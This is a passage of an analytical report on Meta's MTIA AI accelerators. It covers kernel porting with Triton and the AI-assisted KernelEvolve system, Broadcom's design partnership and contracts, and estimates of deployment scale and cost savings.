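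The researchers also tested every combination of operation, number format and data shape from ten of Meta's internal models. About 94.5% of the inference cases and 94.7% of the training cases passed. Most failures came from limits of the MTIA hardware, such as a fixed-function unit that could not handle the case. Engineers have to supply another kernel for these cases or change the model.

### Where GPU code does not fit

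A Triton program can run on both GPUs and MTIA, but it may run slowly on one of them, often because of how it accesses memory. Triton programs usually calculate a separate address for every number they read. A GPU handles this well because each thread can fetch its own number. On MTIA 200, the fast method is a block transfer, which needs a regular pattern defined by a starting address, the dimensions of the block and the distance between its rows.

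The compiler therefore searches the address calculations for such a pattern. If it finds one, a single command can fetch the whole block. If not, a RISC-V core has to load the numbers individually, which is much slower. Zhu and colleagues tried to move 16 GPU kernels. Two of them used remainders after division to make addresses wrap round at the end of a table, and the compiler couldn't recognise the pattern. Minor changes fixed both, and the new versions still worked on GPUs.

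Data reuse causes a similar problem, because programs have to manage a PE's local memory themselves. Standard Triton has no way to select part of a block that is already on the chip. Meta added a command that does this, which the most performance-critical kernels can use.

Dividing the work between PEs can also make a large difference. In the attention layers of many models, each position in a sequence looks only at earlier positions, so later positions take more work. Suppose eight tasks take 1 to 8 units of time and there are two PEs:

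| Method | First PE | Second PE | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26 | 26 |
| Zigzag | 1 + 4 + 5 + 8 = 18 | 2 + 3 + 6 + 7 = 18 | 18 |

In this example, the zigzag order is 1.44 times as fast. With 64 PEs and many tasks, the last PE would do almost twice the average work under the first method, so the best possible speedup is nearly twofold. Zhu and colleagues measured up to 1.8 times on a production workload. The compiler offers both methods and lets programmers select one, because the best choice can depend on information available only when the model runs.

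### Writing kernels with AI

Even with Triton, new chips create a lot of work. *KernelEvolve*, which Meta first published in December 2025 and revised in July 2026, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one platform. At that rate, optimising kernels for 160 operations on a new chip would take one expert 320 to 1,280 weeks. To finish within six months, Meta would need between 12 and 49 full-time experts. The real number depends on how many kernels Meta can reuse from the previous chip, and many simple kernels take less time.

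*KernelEvolve* also explains why a single missing kernel can matter. Before an advertising model calculates a score, it must prepare its input, for example by converting an ID into a row number in an embedding table. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 such preparation steps. They involve little arithmetic, but if the accelerator has no kernel for one of them, the model cannot run entirely on the accelerator. The CPUs in accelerator servers are too weak to take over these steps.

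One alternative is to prepare the data on separate CPU servers, which adds a trip across the network. Meta measured the effect on a production model that runs on MTIA. When the service that requested the score prepared the data itself and contacted the MTIA server directly, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds. With separate CPU servers in between, the figure rose to 97 milliseconds, close to Meta's limit of around 100 for such models.

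The KernelEvolve system uses AI to write the missing kernels. It treats the task as a search:

1. The system looks up information about the target chip and adds it to the instructions for a language model, which writes a kernel.
2. Test programs check whether the kernel gives the right results and measure its speed.
3. The system selects a promising version, and the language model tries to improve it with the help of the measurements.
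4. The search continues until it meets a stopping condition, such as a time limit.

The system solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. It also produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. Meta used it for production models on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and "MTIA v3", which is very probably an older name for MTIA 300. Meta reports that development time fell from weeks to hours.

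These results are strongest on correctness, but a correct kernel can still be slow. The test also covered less than a third of PyTorch's full library, which has more than 540 operations. The largest speedup over standard PyTorch code was 17 times, but that was across all of Meta's production uses and hardware, so it isn't a good estimate of what a typical MTIA kernel gains. Correct kernels may be the more urgent need for a new chip, since a missing kernel can prevent a model from running at all, while a slow one makes it more expensive to run.

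### Do models need rewriting for MTIA?

In its roadmap, Meta claims that no "MTIA-specific rewrites are required to enable models", and that it can therefore run the same production models on GPUs and MTIA at the same time. The claim is plausible if "enable" means getting a model to run. Engineers can use the same PyTorch commands as on a GPU. About 94.5% of the inference test cases passed automatically, and 11 of the 16 GPU kernels worked well enough without changes.

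It is much less accurate if it means running a model economically. The advertising model HC3 became cheaper to run on MTIA 200 than on a GPU only after eight months of work, some of which changed the model itself. Meta also describes MTIA-specific Triton commands, which allow for such work on kernels where performance matters most.

Eight months is also longer than the interval Meta plans between chips, so if every important model needed that much work for every generation, engineers would not finish with one chip before the next arrived. The schedule depends on most of the work carrying over. That is more likely between MTIA 400, 450 and 500, which have similar designs, than it was between GPUs and MTIA 200. Engineers should also need less effort to work around slow memory now that the chips have HBM. But they will have to find out which parts of each model tolerate the new 4-bit formats.

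The first tests of MTIA 450 support the narrower version of Meta's claim. Engineers ran Meta's own models on the first day, which they could hardly have done if the models had needed rewriting.

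## What does Broadcom do, and how has its role changed?

Meta's engineers can work on several chips at once partly because Broadcom works with them on chip design, packaging and networking. Broadcom sells networking chips and helps other companies build their own processors. In April 2026, Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt of chips from this partnership. Meta did not name Broadcom when it launched its first two chips, so it is hard to tell how much Broadcom's role has grown and how much Meta has simply become more open about it.

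### How companies divide the work on a custom chip

A company that wants its own accelerator usually shares the work with a design partner and a manufacturer:

1. **Architecture.** The customer decides how many compute blocks the chip needs, how much memory, and which number formats. Engineers then describe the logic in code that specifies what each circuit does.
2. **Circuit blocks.** The partner supplies tested designs for parts that most accelerators need, such as the connections to HBM and to other chips.
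3. **Physical design.** Engineers turn the logic into a layout of billions of transistors and wires. They check that signals arrive on time and that no part overheats. Sending the finished layout to the manufacturer is called tape-out.
4. **Manufacturing.** A chip factory, in this case TSMC's, prints the layout onto silicon wafers.
5. **Packaging.** The partner or the manufacturer joins the dies and the HBM stacks in one package and tests it.
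6. **Networking.** Switches and cables connect the finished chips.

The circuit blocks are a large part of what the partner offers. One of the most difficult is the SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), which moves data on and off a chip at high speed. Inside the chip, data travels along many slow parallel wires. The SerDes combines it into one fast stream, and a second SerDes at the other end separates it again. At 200 gigabits per second, a new bit arrives every 5 trillionths of a second on average, and the receiver has to recognise it after the cable has weakened and distorted the signal. If the twelve 800-gigabit network interfaces in MTIA 300 use 200-gigabit connections, the chip needs 48 of them in each direction.

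If Meta developed such circuits itself, it would be doing so for its own chips alone, and would have to adapt them to each new manufacturing process. Broadcom can spread the cost over six customers for custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs. In StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Broadcom's September 2, 2026 investor call, chief executive Hock Tan lists SerDes, links between chips, HBM integration and packaging among the company's strengths. Broadcom's XPU platform combines the customer's silicon with standard logic, memory and high-speed connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029*.

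Neither company has published a full breakdown of the work on MTIA. The table separates what they or reporters have stated from what the usual division of work suggests:

| Part of the work | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overall architecture and PEs | Mainly Meta | Meta's technical papers |
| RISC-V cores | Andes, at least for MTIA 100 | Patel and Wong's report |
| SerDes and HBM connections | Probably Broadcom | Inferred from its XPU platform |
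| Physical design | Probably Broadcom, perhaps with Meta | Inferred; Meta mentions only "chip design" |
| Packaging | Broadcom has a part | Meta's announcement |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Meta's specifications |
| Ethernet networking | Broadcom | Meta's announcement |
| Software | Mainly Meta | Meta's technical papers |

The network chiplets are the hardest part to attribute to either company. Meta probably specified the message engines, because they closely follow the instructions of the communication software it developed together with MTIA 300. The twelve network interfaces are closer to Broadcom's usual business. Meta calls them built-in but has not stated who designed them.

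### What Meta disclosed, and when

Meta's 2023 post on MTIA 100 credits only its own teams, and its April 2024 post on MTIA 200 does not name Broadcom either. However, Meta (2024) had already announced in February 2024 that Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, was joining its board.

Meta had to disclose its payments to Broadcom because of the board seat, since US-listed companies must report large transactions with businesses that their directors run. The disclosure is the clearest evidence of how much work Broadcom was doing. For 2025, Meta reported paying Broadcom about $2.3 billion for chip design, development, engineering services and components, according to GMT8 Press' *Meta paid $15.6 billion to Broadcom last year* (2026). (The headline figure is probably the same amount in Chinese yuan.) The total includes parts that Meta bought indirectly, and some of it may be for networking equipment in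 GPU clusters, so it is an upper limit on what Meta paid Broadcom for MTIA that year.

In March 2026, Meta called MTIA "our family of homegrown AI chips developed in close partnership with Broadcom". Taken literally, this covers all six chips, including the two that Meta had launched without mentioning a partner. It doesn't specify Broadcom's work on each chip, so Broadcom may have done much less on MTIA 100 than on MTIA 400.

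The chip designs suggest that Broadcom did much more of the work on later generations, even if it contributed to all of them. From MTIA 300 onwards, the chips rely on chiplets, HBM and built-in networking, the areas in which Broadcom specialises.

### The agreement of April 14, 2026

On April 14, 2026, Meta and Broadcom announced an "expanded partnership" (Meta, 2026) to develop several generations of MTIA. Broadcom works on chip design, advanced packaging and networking, and the chips use its XPU platform. It also supplies Ethernet technology to connect Meta's AI clusters. According to Tom's Hardware, this covers links within racks, between racks and between data centres.

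Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt of hardware, measured by the electricity it draws. Meta called this the first phase of a "multi-gigawatt rollout" but did not commit to a total. The companies did not publish a price, but Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) describes the partnership as worth several billion dollars.

TechSpot also reports that the agreement runs through 2029 and that Broadcom said the chips would be the first AI silicon made on a 2-nanometre process. Neither detail is in Meta's announcement. A newer process fits more transistors into the same area and usually reduces the power each one needs. MTIA 300 uses a 3-nanometre process for its compute chiplet, so the 2-nanometre chip must be a later one, but it is unclear which.

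These statements, and those Broadcom has made since, differ in how firm they are:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| More than 1 GW of MTIA | Commitment by Meta; Broadcom had received an order for 1 GW by June 2026 |
| 3 GW by the end of 2028 | Broadcom's expectation |
| Three MTIA generations by the end of 2027 | Broadcom's delivery plan |
| Joint work through 2029 | Reported length of the agreement |
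| First AI chip on a 2-nanometre process | Broadcom's announcement, without a published date |

Meta has not disclosed whether, under the commitment, it would owe Broadcom anything if it bought less than 1 gigawatt, or whether it can choose which chip generations make up the total.

### From director to adviser

The companies announced on the same day that Tan would leave Meta's board when his term ended. Meta gave the size of the expanded partnership as the reason. He left at the annual meeting on May 27, 2026, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

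Serving as a Meta director while running Broadcom gave Tan a conflict of interest, because he had to act in the interests of both companies' shareholders, and Meta's benefit if it pays less for its chips while Broadcom's benefit if Meta pays more. The conflict mattered more when Meta was about to order chips by the gigawatt than when Broadcom was one supplier among many.

Tan still has influence at Meta after leaving its board. He now advises the company, including on its custom chip plans, which determine how much Meta buys from Broadcom. Meta can ignore his advice, and it benefits from his knowledge of what is feasible to manufacture. But the relationship will probably become less visible, because Meta may no longer have to disclose its payments to Broadcom once Tan has been off the board for a full financial year.

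### What Broadcom has told investors

TechSpot reports that investors had questioned how much Broadcom would gain from Meta's chip plans, and that Broadcom used the April announcement to stress that MTIA was on track.

On Broadcom's investor call of June 3, 2026, Tan said the company expected to deploy 3 gigawatts under the agreement by the end of 2028. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, he also said Broadcom had received the initial order for 1 gigawatt, covering both accelerators and networking, and would start delivery in the second half of 2027. The other 2 gigawatts were a forecast.

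Tan repeated the 3-gigawatt figure on September 2 and said Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027. He also said production shipments of a chip for "inference and recommendation at scale" would begin that quarter (early August to about the start of November). The three generations are almost certainly MTIA 400, 450 and 500, since MTIA 300 was already in production in March. MTIA 400 also fits the timing of the shipments, because it was due to enter production in September.

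The two calls are not fully consistent. If the 1-gigawatt order starts in the second half of 2027, it cannot include the MTIA 400s that Broadcom expected to ship in autumn 2026. Those chips may belong to an earlier, separate order, or Broadcom may have brought deliveries forward. Tan may also have meant Broadcom's financial year, whose second half begins in about May. In that case, the order could include some of the MTIA 450s that Meta wants to deploy in the first half of calendar 2027, as well as the MTIA 500s due at the end of that calendar year.

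Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, quotes Tan as expecting Broadcom to ship $350 billion of AI chips to its main customers over two years, for about 30 gigawatts of computing. At that average of nearly $12 billion per gigawatt, Meta's 3 gigawatts would cost $35 billion, about fifteen times what Meta paid Broadcom in 2025. This is a rough estimate, because Meta's chips may cost more or less than the average and the mix of accelerators and switches differs between customers.

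Millward reports that memory shortages and construction delays can also hold up customers' data centres after the chips arrive. Tan said Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but had taken these delays into account in its forecast. Meta faces the same risks, so some of the 3 gigawatts could be delivered but not yet in use by the end of 2028.

### A smaller customer with powerful neighbours

Meta shares Broadcom with some of its main competitors in AI. On the September call, Tan gave these expectations for the companies' custom chips:

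| Customer | Expected deployment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW more in 2027 and 10 GW more in 2028 |
| OpenAI | 1.3 GW in 2027 and over 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | 3 GW in total through 2028 |
| Google | Tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year |

By these figures, Meta's 3 gigawatts are less than a fifth of Anthropic's 16. That could matter because Tan said that Broadcom's orders for 2027 exceeded the supply it had secured. StatementDog lists advanced wafers, HBM and substrates (the boards inside a chip's package) as possible bottlenecks. If Broadcom had to choose between customers, it would have good commercial reasons to serve larger ones first. Its public statements don't suggest that it has put larger customers ahead of Meta, and a firm order should offer some protection.

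Meta also benefits from sharing Broadcom with other customers. Broadcom buys manufacturing capacity on a scale that Meta could hardly match for MTIA alone, and it is building its own substrate factory in Singapore. Solving a SerDes or packaging problem for one customer can also save its engineers time on another customer's chip.

The best argument for staying with Broadcom is its record of finishing chips. Tan said it had consistently taken Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) from definition to production fastest, without revising the design after tape-out. Each revision can add months, because the factory has to make new chips before engineers can test the change. Tan has an obvious interest in making this claim. Early tests of MTIA 400 and 450 went well, which is consistent with his claim, but the results also reflect Meta's own design work.

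### Could Meta use another partner?

A company can divide its chips between design partners, as Google does. Broadcom works on the TPU 8i, for inference, and the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek works on the TPU 8t, for training. Tan accepted in June that Google would want "some diversity of sources". By September he was pointing out that the 8i had started shipping before the 8t, although work on MediaTek's chip had begun earlier. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the chips do different jobs, but it illustrates the risk of bringing in a second partner. A late chip would be particularly awkward for Meta because its schedule is tight.

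Reports have also linked Meta with MediaTek, Arm and Qualcomm. TechSpot mentions a custom-chip partnership with Arm, whose processor designs are widely used in phones and servers, alongside Meta's deals with Nvidia and AMD. None of these companies appears to have replaced Broadcom on the announced MTIA chips. Broadcom expects to deliver three generations by the end of 2027, the same number that remain on Meta's roadmap.

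Buying Rivos gave Meta a team of chip designers and an architecture of its own, which could eventually have reduced its need for outside help. But Meta planned to use Rivos's technology in Olympus, the training chip it cancelled. The engineers may be useful on other projects, but Meta still needs SerDes, packaging and factory capacity, which a start-up's processor design does not provide.

Changing partners mid-roadmap would also be expensive, because Meta's schedule depends on reusing parts. If some of the reused blocks belong to Broadcom, a new partner would have to replace them and retest the whole chip. Meta could more easily bring in a second company for a later generation while Broadcom continued with the current ones.

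Meta's strongest protection is therefore its other accelerators, which are part of what it calls a "portfolio approach". Burke (2026), in *Meta’s MTIA Partnership With Broadcom Solidifies the Future of XPUs*, interprets MTIA's role as lowering the cost of inference rather than replacing other hardware. If Broadcom raised its prices or missed a deadline, Meta could run more of its models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Having a credible chip of its own also helps Meta negotiate with GPU makers.

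The protection is weaker for networking. Broadcom makes switches for clusters of GPUs as well as XPUs, so Meta could buy fewer MTIA chips and still depend on Broadcom to connect the chips that replace them. A rack of 72 MTIA 400s needs about 690 terabits per second of switching capacity for its fastest links alone. That would take at least seven of Broadcom's 100-terabit Tomahawk 6 switches, if Meta uses that model. Tan said in June that no other company was shipping an Ethernet switch with this much capacity.

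### One supplier's margin for another's

Meta still pays a profit margin to Broadcom, although ServeTheHome described in-house chips as a way to stop paying vendors' margins. Whether Meta saves money depends on how much lower Broadcom's margin is than other vendors' and on how many chips the design cost is spread across.

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct cost of making a product. A small difference in a high margin has a large effect on the price. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, the price is $10,000 divided by one minus the margin:

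| Gross margin | Price |
|---|---|
| 75% | $40,000 |
| 70% | $33,300 |
| 60% | $25,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 |

These are hypothetical prices, because neither company has published what an MTIA chip costs. Broadcom's chip business as a whole had a gross margin of about 70% in the quarter it reported in June. In the next quarter, its operating margin of 61% and operating expenses of 6% of revenue imply 67%. (The transcript of the September call gives 76%, which does not fit the other two figures.)

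Broadcom's margin on MTIA is probably lower than this. Kirsten Spears, then Broadcom's chief financial officer, said in June that custom accelerators had lower margins than the company's other chips, while AI networking had "very rich margins". Meta's order includes both, so the higher margins on switches may offset part of what it saves on accelerators. Meta would also need switches if it used GPUs, though not necessarily from Broadcom.

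Memory further complicates the calculation. In September, Spears's successor, Amie Thuener, attributed part of the fall in Broadcom's gross margin to the growing amount of memory in its XPUs. This suggests Broadcom buys the HBM for at least some customers and includes it in the price. But Millward writes that Broadcom does not supply memory to customers. If Meta buys the HBM for MTIA itself, Broadcom's margin applies to a smaller part of the chip's cost.

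Meta has to weigh the lower price of its own chips against the cost of developing them. Suppose a GPU costs $40,000, a comparable MTIA chip costs $25,000, and Meta spends $1 billion designing a generation and writing its software. Meta would have to use about 67,000 of the chips to recover the $1 billion, which is easier with a large order.

Tan presents the savings as much more certain. He told investors that OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, could run leading models at half the cost of a GPU, and that a chip designed for a company's own language models "will outperform any GPU". MTIA 100's results give some reason to doubt this, since it did clearly worse than a GPU on the most complex model in Meta's tests.

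Meta also gets less for its money than a GPU customer does. Nvidia sells complete racks with mature software, while Broadcom sells "only chips", as Spears put it, so Meta has to arrange the racks and software. Meta could resell a GPU it no longer needed, but an MTIA chip is of little use to anyone else. In return, Meta can decide which circuits the chip contains and when to replace it.

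## How many MTIA chips does Meta use, and how much of its computing do they supply?

Meta had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips by March 2026 but has not published an exact number. Most were probably MTIA 200s, and 300,000 of those draw about 26 megawatts, well under 1% of the computing capacity Meta reportedly planned to have by the end of 2026. MTIA's share should rise in 2027, when Broadcom is due to start delivering a 1-gigawatt order. Most of the savings that analysts expect also depend on those deliveries.

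### What Meta has disclosed

The first indication of scale dates from 2024. MTIA 200 went into production in 16 data centre regions less than nine months after Meta received the first chips, according to Rijo. Meta was therefore using the chip widely, but the number of regions doesn't indicate how many chips each one had.

Meta said in March 2026, in a passage about its first two generations of MTIA chips, that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. MTIA 100 was experimental and MTIA 300 had only recently entered production, so MTIA 200 must account for most of the total. Meta wrote that its large deployments had shown MTIA's strength in recommendation inference.

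Since then, Meta has talked about gigawatts rather than numbers of chips. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company was "rolling out more than 1GW of our own custom silicon". He was probably referring to the commitment Meta had announced two weeks earlier, because Broadcom said in June that it would start delivering the 1-gigawatt order in the second half of 2027. The technology newspaper Digitimes instead took him to mean that Meta was already deploying more than 1GW.

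Meta's later statements add little. Chief financial officer Susan Li gave reasons for designing chips but no quantities in her prepared remarks for Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*. AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* gives no figure for MTIA in its summary of the October call.

### Andromeda and other advertising models

The best-documented use of MTIA is Andromeda, Meta's retrieval system for ads. When Meta presented it in December 2024, Andromeda ran on MTIA and on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU. Rijo reports that Meta claimed its retrieval models' capacity had increased 10,000-fold. Recall, the share of the most suitable ads that retrieval finds, rose by 6%, and ad quality rose by 8% for selected groups.

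In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said Andromeda could now run on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. Together with changes to the models, this nearly tripled the system's computing efficiency. MTIA probably contributed little to this gain, because Andromeda already used MTIA in 2024, so the new hardware was AMD's. Li also did not separate the effect of the hardware from that of the model changes.

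MTIA's role in retrieval may also change. In July 2026, Meta announced that it had put a first generative model into its advertising retrieval system. The model predicts the best advertisement for each person instead of scoring every possible one. Meta did not specify the hardware in its announcement. If the model generates its answer token by token, MTIA 200's slow memory would be a disadvantage, as it was with Llama.

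GPUs do much of the heaviest work, such as training the GEM advertising model. Meta doubled the number of GPUs it used for GEM in the last quarter of 2025. It transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models that choose advertisements for users. Because Meta has not said which chips run those smaller models, Rijo concludes that MTIA's share of advertising decisions is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues report that models that can run on AMD GPUs make up over 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the computing resources they use. AMD's actual share of Meta's computing could be much lower, because a compatible model may still run mostly on other hardware. No similar figure for MTIA appears to be public.

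### Why the number of chips is misleading

If Meta has 300,000 MTIA 200s, the chips alone would draw 25.5 megawatts at 85 watts each. They would fill 12,500 servers. If each server uses four times as much power as an MTIA 100 server, it would draw roughly 3.1 kilowatts, for a total of about 39 megawatts including the chips, before cooling.

The same 300,000 chips look large or small depending on the measure. This table shows how many MTIA 400s would match them:

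| Measure | 300,000 MTIA 200s | Equivalent number of MTIA 400s |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory, at 128 GB per MTIA 200 | 38 million GB | 133,000 |
| Thermal design power | 25.5 MW | 21,000 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 53 quintillion | 17,700 |
| Memory bandwidth | 61 million GB/s | 6,700 |

The MTIA 200 fleet can store as much embedding-table data as 133,000 of the newer chips. For generating text, which depends on memory bandwidth, it is equivalent to fewer than 7,000 of them, or about 93 racks. In Meta's tests of recommendation inference, 24 MTIA 200s did about as much work as eight GPUs, so the fleet could replace about 100,000 of those GPUs.

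Total power also depends on the mix of chip generations. If 30,000 of the 300,000 chips were MTIA 300s, which use 800 watts each, the total would rise from 26 to 47 megawatts, and the MTIA 300s would draw about half of it.

Power is a better measure for comparing generations, but a gigawatt does not correspond to a fixed number of chips either. The first column of numbers below assumes that the accelerators use all the electricity. The second assumes that they use 65% and that CPUs, networks and other equipment use the rest, roughly as in an MTIA 200 server:

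| Chip | Most chips per gigawatt | Chips per gigawatt at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 (1,200 W) | 833,000 | 542,000 |
| MTIA 450 (1,400 W) | 714,000 | 464,000 |
| MTIA 500 (1,700 W) | 588,000 | 382,000 |

If the gigawatt includes power for cooling, which Meta has not specified, these numbers would be even lower. Meta could therefore describe both its existing chips and the 1-gigawatt order as "hundreds of thousands", although the order would draw more than 20 times as much power as the existing chips.

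A company can also change how much power a chip uses. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta limits its Nvidia B200s to 750 watts, instead of the usual 1,000, so it can cool them with air. A gigawatt of accelerator power would supply 1.33 million B200s at Meta's setting, compared with 1 million at the usual one.

### One gigawatt out of how many?

For Meta, a gigawatt of computing is about one large data centre, such as the 1-gigawatt site in El Paso, Texas, that it announced with the investment firm BlackRock in July 2026.

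Estimates of Meta's total computing capacity are much less certain than the MTIA commitment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, cites a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that Meta planned to expand from about 7 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 14 gigawatts in 2027. Meta declined to comment on the details.

On the July call, an analyst asked about the doubling, and Li replied that Meta was not yet giving an outlook for its 2027 capital spending. In October, according to AlphaSense, Meta was still working on its 2027 budget and capacity plans and promised more specific guidance with its next quarterly results, so the 14 gigawatts may change.

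Bank of America's forecast offers a rough check. The bank expects Meta to add 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027, while the reported plan requires about 7. Meta also rents computing from cloud companies, which could supply the difference. On these figures, MTIA's share would be:

| MTIA capacity | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 MTIA 200s with servers (39 MW) | 7 GW at the end of 2026 | 0.6% |
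| The 1 GW order | 14 GW in 2027 | 7% |
| The 1 GW order | 5–6 GW of new capacity in 2027 | 17–20% |
| Broadcom's expected 3 GW by the end of 2028 | 14 GW, if capacity stopped growing after 2027 | 21% |

The first row leaves out MTIA 300 and any MTIA 400s that Meta has installed, because their numbers are unknown. Even with 900,000 MTIA 200s, the share would be only 1.7%. The 2027 rows are optimistic because they are based on Meta installing the whole order that year. If Broadcom doesn't start delivering until the second half, some chips will probably arrive in 2028.

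The share of power is a reasonable guide to the share of recommendation inference that MTIA 200 could do, because it did about as much work per watt as GPUs in Meta's tests. It is a poorer guide for generative AI, because MTIA 500 has much more memory bandwidth per watt than older GPUs and could therefore generate more text with the same power.

### Purchases from other suppliers

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reported that Meta would keep buying chips from other companies and had just announced deals worth billions of dollars. On the April call, Zuckerberg said Meta was rolling out "significant amounts" of AMD chips as well as new Nvidia systems. He did not give a number for either, so Meta's 2026 purchases cannot be broken down by supplier.

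For comparison, Rijo refers to "millions of bought Nvidia GPUs", but doesn't say over what period. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference and trains models on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X. The MTIA fleet is also described as hundreds of thousands of chips, but similar numbers of chips can use very different amounts of power. If Meta had 300,000 MTIA chips and 300,000 AMD GPUs for inference, and each AMD GPU drew the 1,000 watts that Meta allows the MI350X, the AMD GPUs would use about twelve times as much power as the MTIA chips.

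Meta's spending suggests the same conclusion. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta added $107 billion to its contractual commitments, mainly through multiyear cloud deals and agreements to buy infrastructure. It did not break this total down by supplier, and the total may not include the Broadcom agreement, which Meta announced two weeks after the quarter ended. Broadcom's forecast for its main customers implies an average price of nearly $12 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 1-gigawatt order would cost about a ninth of the $107 billion.

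Meta's total capital spending is larger still. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that it reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that Meta expects $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. That would be almost double the 2025 total. The $2.3 billion that Meta paid Broadcom in 2025 was therefore about 3% of its capital spending that year. Meta may have spent more than this on MTIA, because it also needed servers and buildings for the chips.

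### The $8.5 billion estimate

Bank of America estimates that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. Duprey (2026), in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*, lists four assumptions behind the number:

- Meta adds 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own computing capacity in 2027.
- This capacity costs about $200 billion.
- Chips make up 60% of the cost.
- Meta's own chips are about 40% cheaper than equivalent chips from other companies.

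Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions gives the bank's $8.5 billion, but the result is $48 billion. Chips would cost 60% of $200 billion, or $120 billion, and 40% of that is $48 billion. Meta would save this much only if it used MTIA for all of its new capacity. A saving of $8.5 billion implies that MTIA replaces about 18% of the chips by value, which corresponds to roughly 1 gigawatt and fits the size of the Broadcom order.

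The estimate is sensitive to both MTIA's share and its price. Assuming the same $120 billion for chips, the savings in billions of dollars would be:

| MTIA's share of chips by value | 20% cheaper | 30% cheaper | 40% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 17.7% | 4.2 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

The assumption that MTIA is 40% cheaper is plausible but unproven. The figure is close to the 44% saving that Meta reported for MTIA 200, but the chips due in 2027 use HBM instead of cheaper LPDDR5 and will mainly run generative AI. For MTIA 300, which also has HBM, Meta claimed only a "competitive" cost.

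Broadcom's forecast gives some support for the 40%. Under Bank of America's assumptions, chips cost $20 billion to $24 billion per gigawatt, and Broadcom's average of nearly $12 billion is 42 to 51% lower. But the two figures may not cover the same things. If Meta buys the HBM separately, MTIA costs more than Broadcom's price, and the gap is smaller.

Rising memory prices could also reduce MTIA's percentage saving. For example, if a GPU cost $40,000 and an MTIA chip $24,000, each including $6,000 of HBM, MTIA would be 40% cheaper. If the price of HBM doubled and buyers paid the difference, the chips would cost $46,000 and $30,000, and MTIA would be only about 35% cheaper. Zuckerberg said in April that component costs, particularly memory, were the main reason Meta had raised its capital spending forecast.

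The savings also depend on how much work each chip does. A chip that costs 40% less than a GPU but does 20% less work saves 25% for the same amount of work. If it does 40% less work, it saves nothing. Without test results for MTIA 450 and 500 on real models, it is unclear how much work they will do compared with the GPUs Meta would otherwise buy.

### Development, software and delays

Duprey's assumptions leave out the cost of developing MTIA. Meta has not published this cost, but a cautious estimate is possible. If Meta paid Broadcom $2.3 billion a year for development alone, and employed 2,000 engineers on the chips and their software at $500,000 each per year, the total would be $3.3 billion a year. The Broadcom figure is probably too high, since the real payments in 2025 also covered components. Subtracting the total would reduce the $8.5 billion saving to $5.2 billion. In the least favourable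 case in the table above, where Meta saves $2.4 billion, it would lose money.

Adapting software to MTIA also takes engineering time that a chip budget does not include. Engineers spent eight months adapting the advertising model HC3, time they could not spend improving its predictions. An improvement that raises advertising revenue by 1% would be worth about $2.5 billion a year, based on the $63.1 billion that AlphaSense reports for the third quarter. For Meta's most profitable models, delaying such improvements could cost the company more than it saves with cheaper chips.

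Late delivery would postpone the savings. If Meta received half of the 1-gigawatt order in 2028 instead of 2027, the saving for 2027 would fall from $8.5 billion to about $4.2 billion. Meta would also have less computing capacity while it is scarce. Li said in July that Meta generally values near-term capacity more than later capacity. Meta could try to replace the late MTIA chips with GPUs, but it might have to wait for the GPUs or pay more.

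Meta had to fall back on GPUs once before, when it cancelled the rollout of its first inference chip in 2022. The risk is lower now because Meta already uses many GPUs, MTIA 300 is in production and the first tests of MTIA 450 went well. But Meta has not yet deployed a gigawatt of any of the three chips that will probably make up Broadcom's deliveries through 2027.

### The case that MTIA pays for itself

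MTIA can cover its costs without supplying a large share of Meta's computing. On Bank of America's assumptions, chips for one gigawatt cost about $22 billion, so a 40% saving would be $8.7 billion. If development and software cost $3.3 billion a year, Meta would break even with about 0.4 gigawatts of MTIA a year. If MTIA were only 20% cheaper, Meta would need 0.8 gigawatts a year. Broadcom expects to deploy 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028, well above either threshold.

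Meta also has plenty of work for the chips, because it has 3.6 billion daily users and demand for its generative AI is growing. MTIA 200 has already done some of that work at a lower cost than GPUs.

The earlier savings were probably much smaller than those forecast for 2027. If 300,000 MTIA 200s replaced 100,000 GPUs, and each GPU would have cost $30,000 to buy and run over its lifetime, a 44% saving would be worth $1.3 billion. That is less than one year of the assumed development costs. Much of that development was for later chips, so the savings may have covered the cost of developing MTIA 200, but probably not the cost of the whole programme.

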